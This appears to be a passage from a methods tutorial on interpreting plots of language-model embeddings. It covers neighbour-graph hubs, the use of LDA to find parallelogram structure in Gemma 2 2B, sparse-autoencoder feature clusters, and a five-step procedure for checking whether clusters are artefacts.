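Hubs distort neighbour graphs by linking points that have little else in common. If each point in the example is linked to its two nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, A connects to every other point, including E and F, which are more than 8 units away. E and F each have only one close neighbour, so their second links go to A. A shared-nearest-neighbour graph removes these links because it connects two points only when each is in the other's list. A graph can also link all pairs within a fixed distance. Radovanović and colleagues say that hubs don't occur in such graphs, although points near the mean will probably still have more links than average. In the example, a limit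 of 4 units gives the same links as the shared-nearest-neighbour graph.

Some hubs are informative. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, found many hubs in the comparisons language models make between a context and possible next tokens. These hubs were frequent tokens that are often plausible continuations, so removing them would discard part of what the model predicts. Other comparisons between the models' vectors produced hubs that were only a nuisance. Hubs in a plot that compares hidden states with one another are probably also a nuisance.

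### Parallelograms that appear after a projection

If a model represents "capital of" as a fixed difference between vectors, then the vectors for Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern should form a parallelogram. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for such shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They computed the difference between every pair of vectors and grouped the differences with k-means. This finds parallelograms, because their opposite sides have the same direction and length. Scaling the differences to unit length before grouping them also finds trapezoids, which have two parallel sides that can differ in length.

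The researchers first searched for parallelograms among the feature vectors of sparse autoencoders and found mostly noise. They then tried the model's own hidden states at layer 0, using word pairs with known relations, but the parallelograms were still poor. The main direction of variation among the difference vectors reflected the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. "Switzerland", for example, is much longer than the other three words in its parallelogram, which distorted the shape. Centring couldn't have helped, because it doesn't change the differences between vectors.

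Li, Michaud and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to remove such distractions. LDA finds directions along which the groups differ a lot from each other but vary little internally. This is equivalent to whitening with the within-group covariance and then running PCA on the group means. Word length varies a lot within each relation, so LDA gives it little weight. After the projection, the differences formed much tighter clusters, one for each relation, and the parallelograms and trapezoids became clearer.

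The result is plausible, but tighter clusters alone are weak evidence for it, since LDA uses the labels to choose its directions. If the difference vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many coordinates as vectors, some projection collapses each group to a single point, even if the labels are random. A better test would fit the projection on some word pairs and check whether other pairs with the same relations also cluster. Li, Michaud and colleagues report no such test for the parallelograms. They also show the improvement only for hidden states, which doesn't establish that the sparse-autoencoder features form parallelograms.

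The same study has better controls for its result about larger groups. Li, Michaud and colleagues grouped about 16,000 sparse-autoencoder features from layer 12 by how often they fired within the same 256 tokens. They tried five measures of co-occurrence and coloured a single t-SNE plot by each grouping. All five measures produced a group of code and mathematics features that occupied its own region of the plot.

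That agreement is reassuring because the five measures treat rare features very differently. The simple matching coefficient counts a block of text as a match even if neither feature fires in it. Two features that each fire in 1% of blocks, but never together, score 0.98 on that measure and 0 on Jaccard similarity.

They also compared the groupings with clusters based on the cosine similarity of the feature vectors. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the cluster labels. In a second test, a classifier predicted a feature's group from its vector, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher than with random vectors. These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because even a weak relationship becomes highly significant with 16,000 features.

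Whitening would remove a third result, the power-law decay in the variances of the feature vectors along their principal directions. The decay was steepest in the middle layers, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12 compared with −0.24 at layer 0. Whitening makes all of these variances equal, so the slope would be 0 in every layer.

### A checking procedure

Five checks catch most of these problems.

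1. Inspect the norms, the average cosine of random pairs and the largest coordinate's share of the variance. If the norms are nearly equal, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity will mostly agree. A high average cosine suggests centring. A coordinate with more than about 1% of the variance, Parupudi's threshold, suggests standardising or removing the top components. Counting how often each point appears in other neighbourhoods reveals hubs. If the counts varied only by chance, with k = 10 about one point in 20,000 would reach 25.

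2. Compare the number of points with the number of coordinates. If there are fewer points than coordinates, or not many more, the researcher shouldn't whiten with the plotted points' own covariance. The same applies to projections that use labels, such as LDA.

3. Redraw the plot under choices that really differ. Raw vectors, unit-normalised vectors, vectors centred and then unit-normalised, and standardised vectors make a reasonable set, all with Euclidean distance. Adding the angle or Pearson correlation to a cosine plot is hardly a separate check. Parupudi found that cosine, angular and correlation similarity agreed with human labels almost equally well, with scores that differed by at most 0.0002 for every encoder and dataset. t-SNE can also give different layouts for different starting positions, so each version needs several runs to show how much of the variation comes from the measure.

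4. Measure neighbour overlap in the original space. For each pair of choices, this means averaging the Jaccard index over all the points, with k close to the number of neighbours that the plotting method uses. Cain's before-and-after comparison is a good model. The result needs a baseline, especially for small samples. For the six example points with k = 2, the overlap between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity is 0.44, but two random lists would already overlap by 0.30 on average. With 1,000 points and k = 10, random lists overlap by only about 0.005.

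5. Run the same steps on data that can't contain the pattern. For a claim about clusters, the researcher can draw random vectors from a normal distribution with the sample's own mean and covariance. These vectors keep the shared component and any dominant coordinates, but they have no real clusters. For a claim about labelled groups, the researcher can shuffle the labels and repeat every step that used them, including the projection. Some clumps will appear anyway, as the UMAP tutorial notes about its random colours. Controls of this kind exposed the problem with right angles between concepts after whitening.

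If the overlap in the fourth check is high but the plots look different, the plotting method is probably causing the difference. If the overlap is low, the vectors themselves have largely different neighbours under each measure, and no plotting setting will change that.

### Clusters that survive only one choice

A cluster that appears under only one choice can still be real. It shows that the points are alike in some way that the other choices hide.

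| The cluster appears only | Possible reason | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| with raw Euclidean distance | the points have similar norms | colour the points by norm |
| with raw cosine similarity | the points share a large coordinate | compute each coordinate's contribution |
| after centring | a shared component was hiding small differences | use the mean of a larger sample |
| after standardisation | the pattern lies in coordinates with little variance | repeat with new examples |
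| after a projection chosen with labels | some direction separates those labels | test held-out examples and shuffled labels |

In each case, the claim should include the choice it depends on. "The capital-city steps are parallel once word length is removed" describes a successful LDA result more accurately than "the model stores capitals as parallelograms". The first description is still useful, because a later layer could read the relation from the remaining directions.

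A plot cannot show whether the model does so. To find out, a researcher has to change the vectors along those directions and see whether the outputs change as expected. Park, Choe and Veitch ran a test of this kind with the male-to-female vector in Llama 2.
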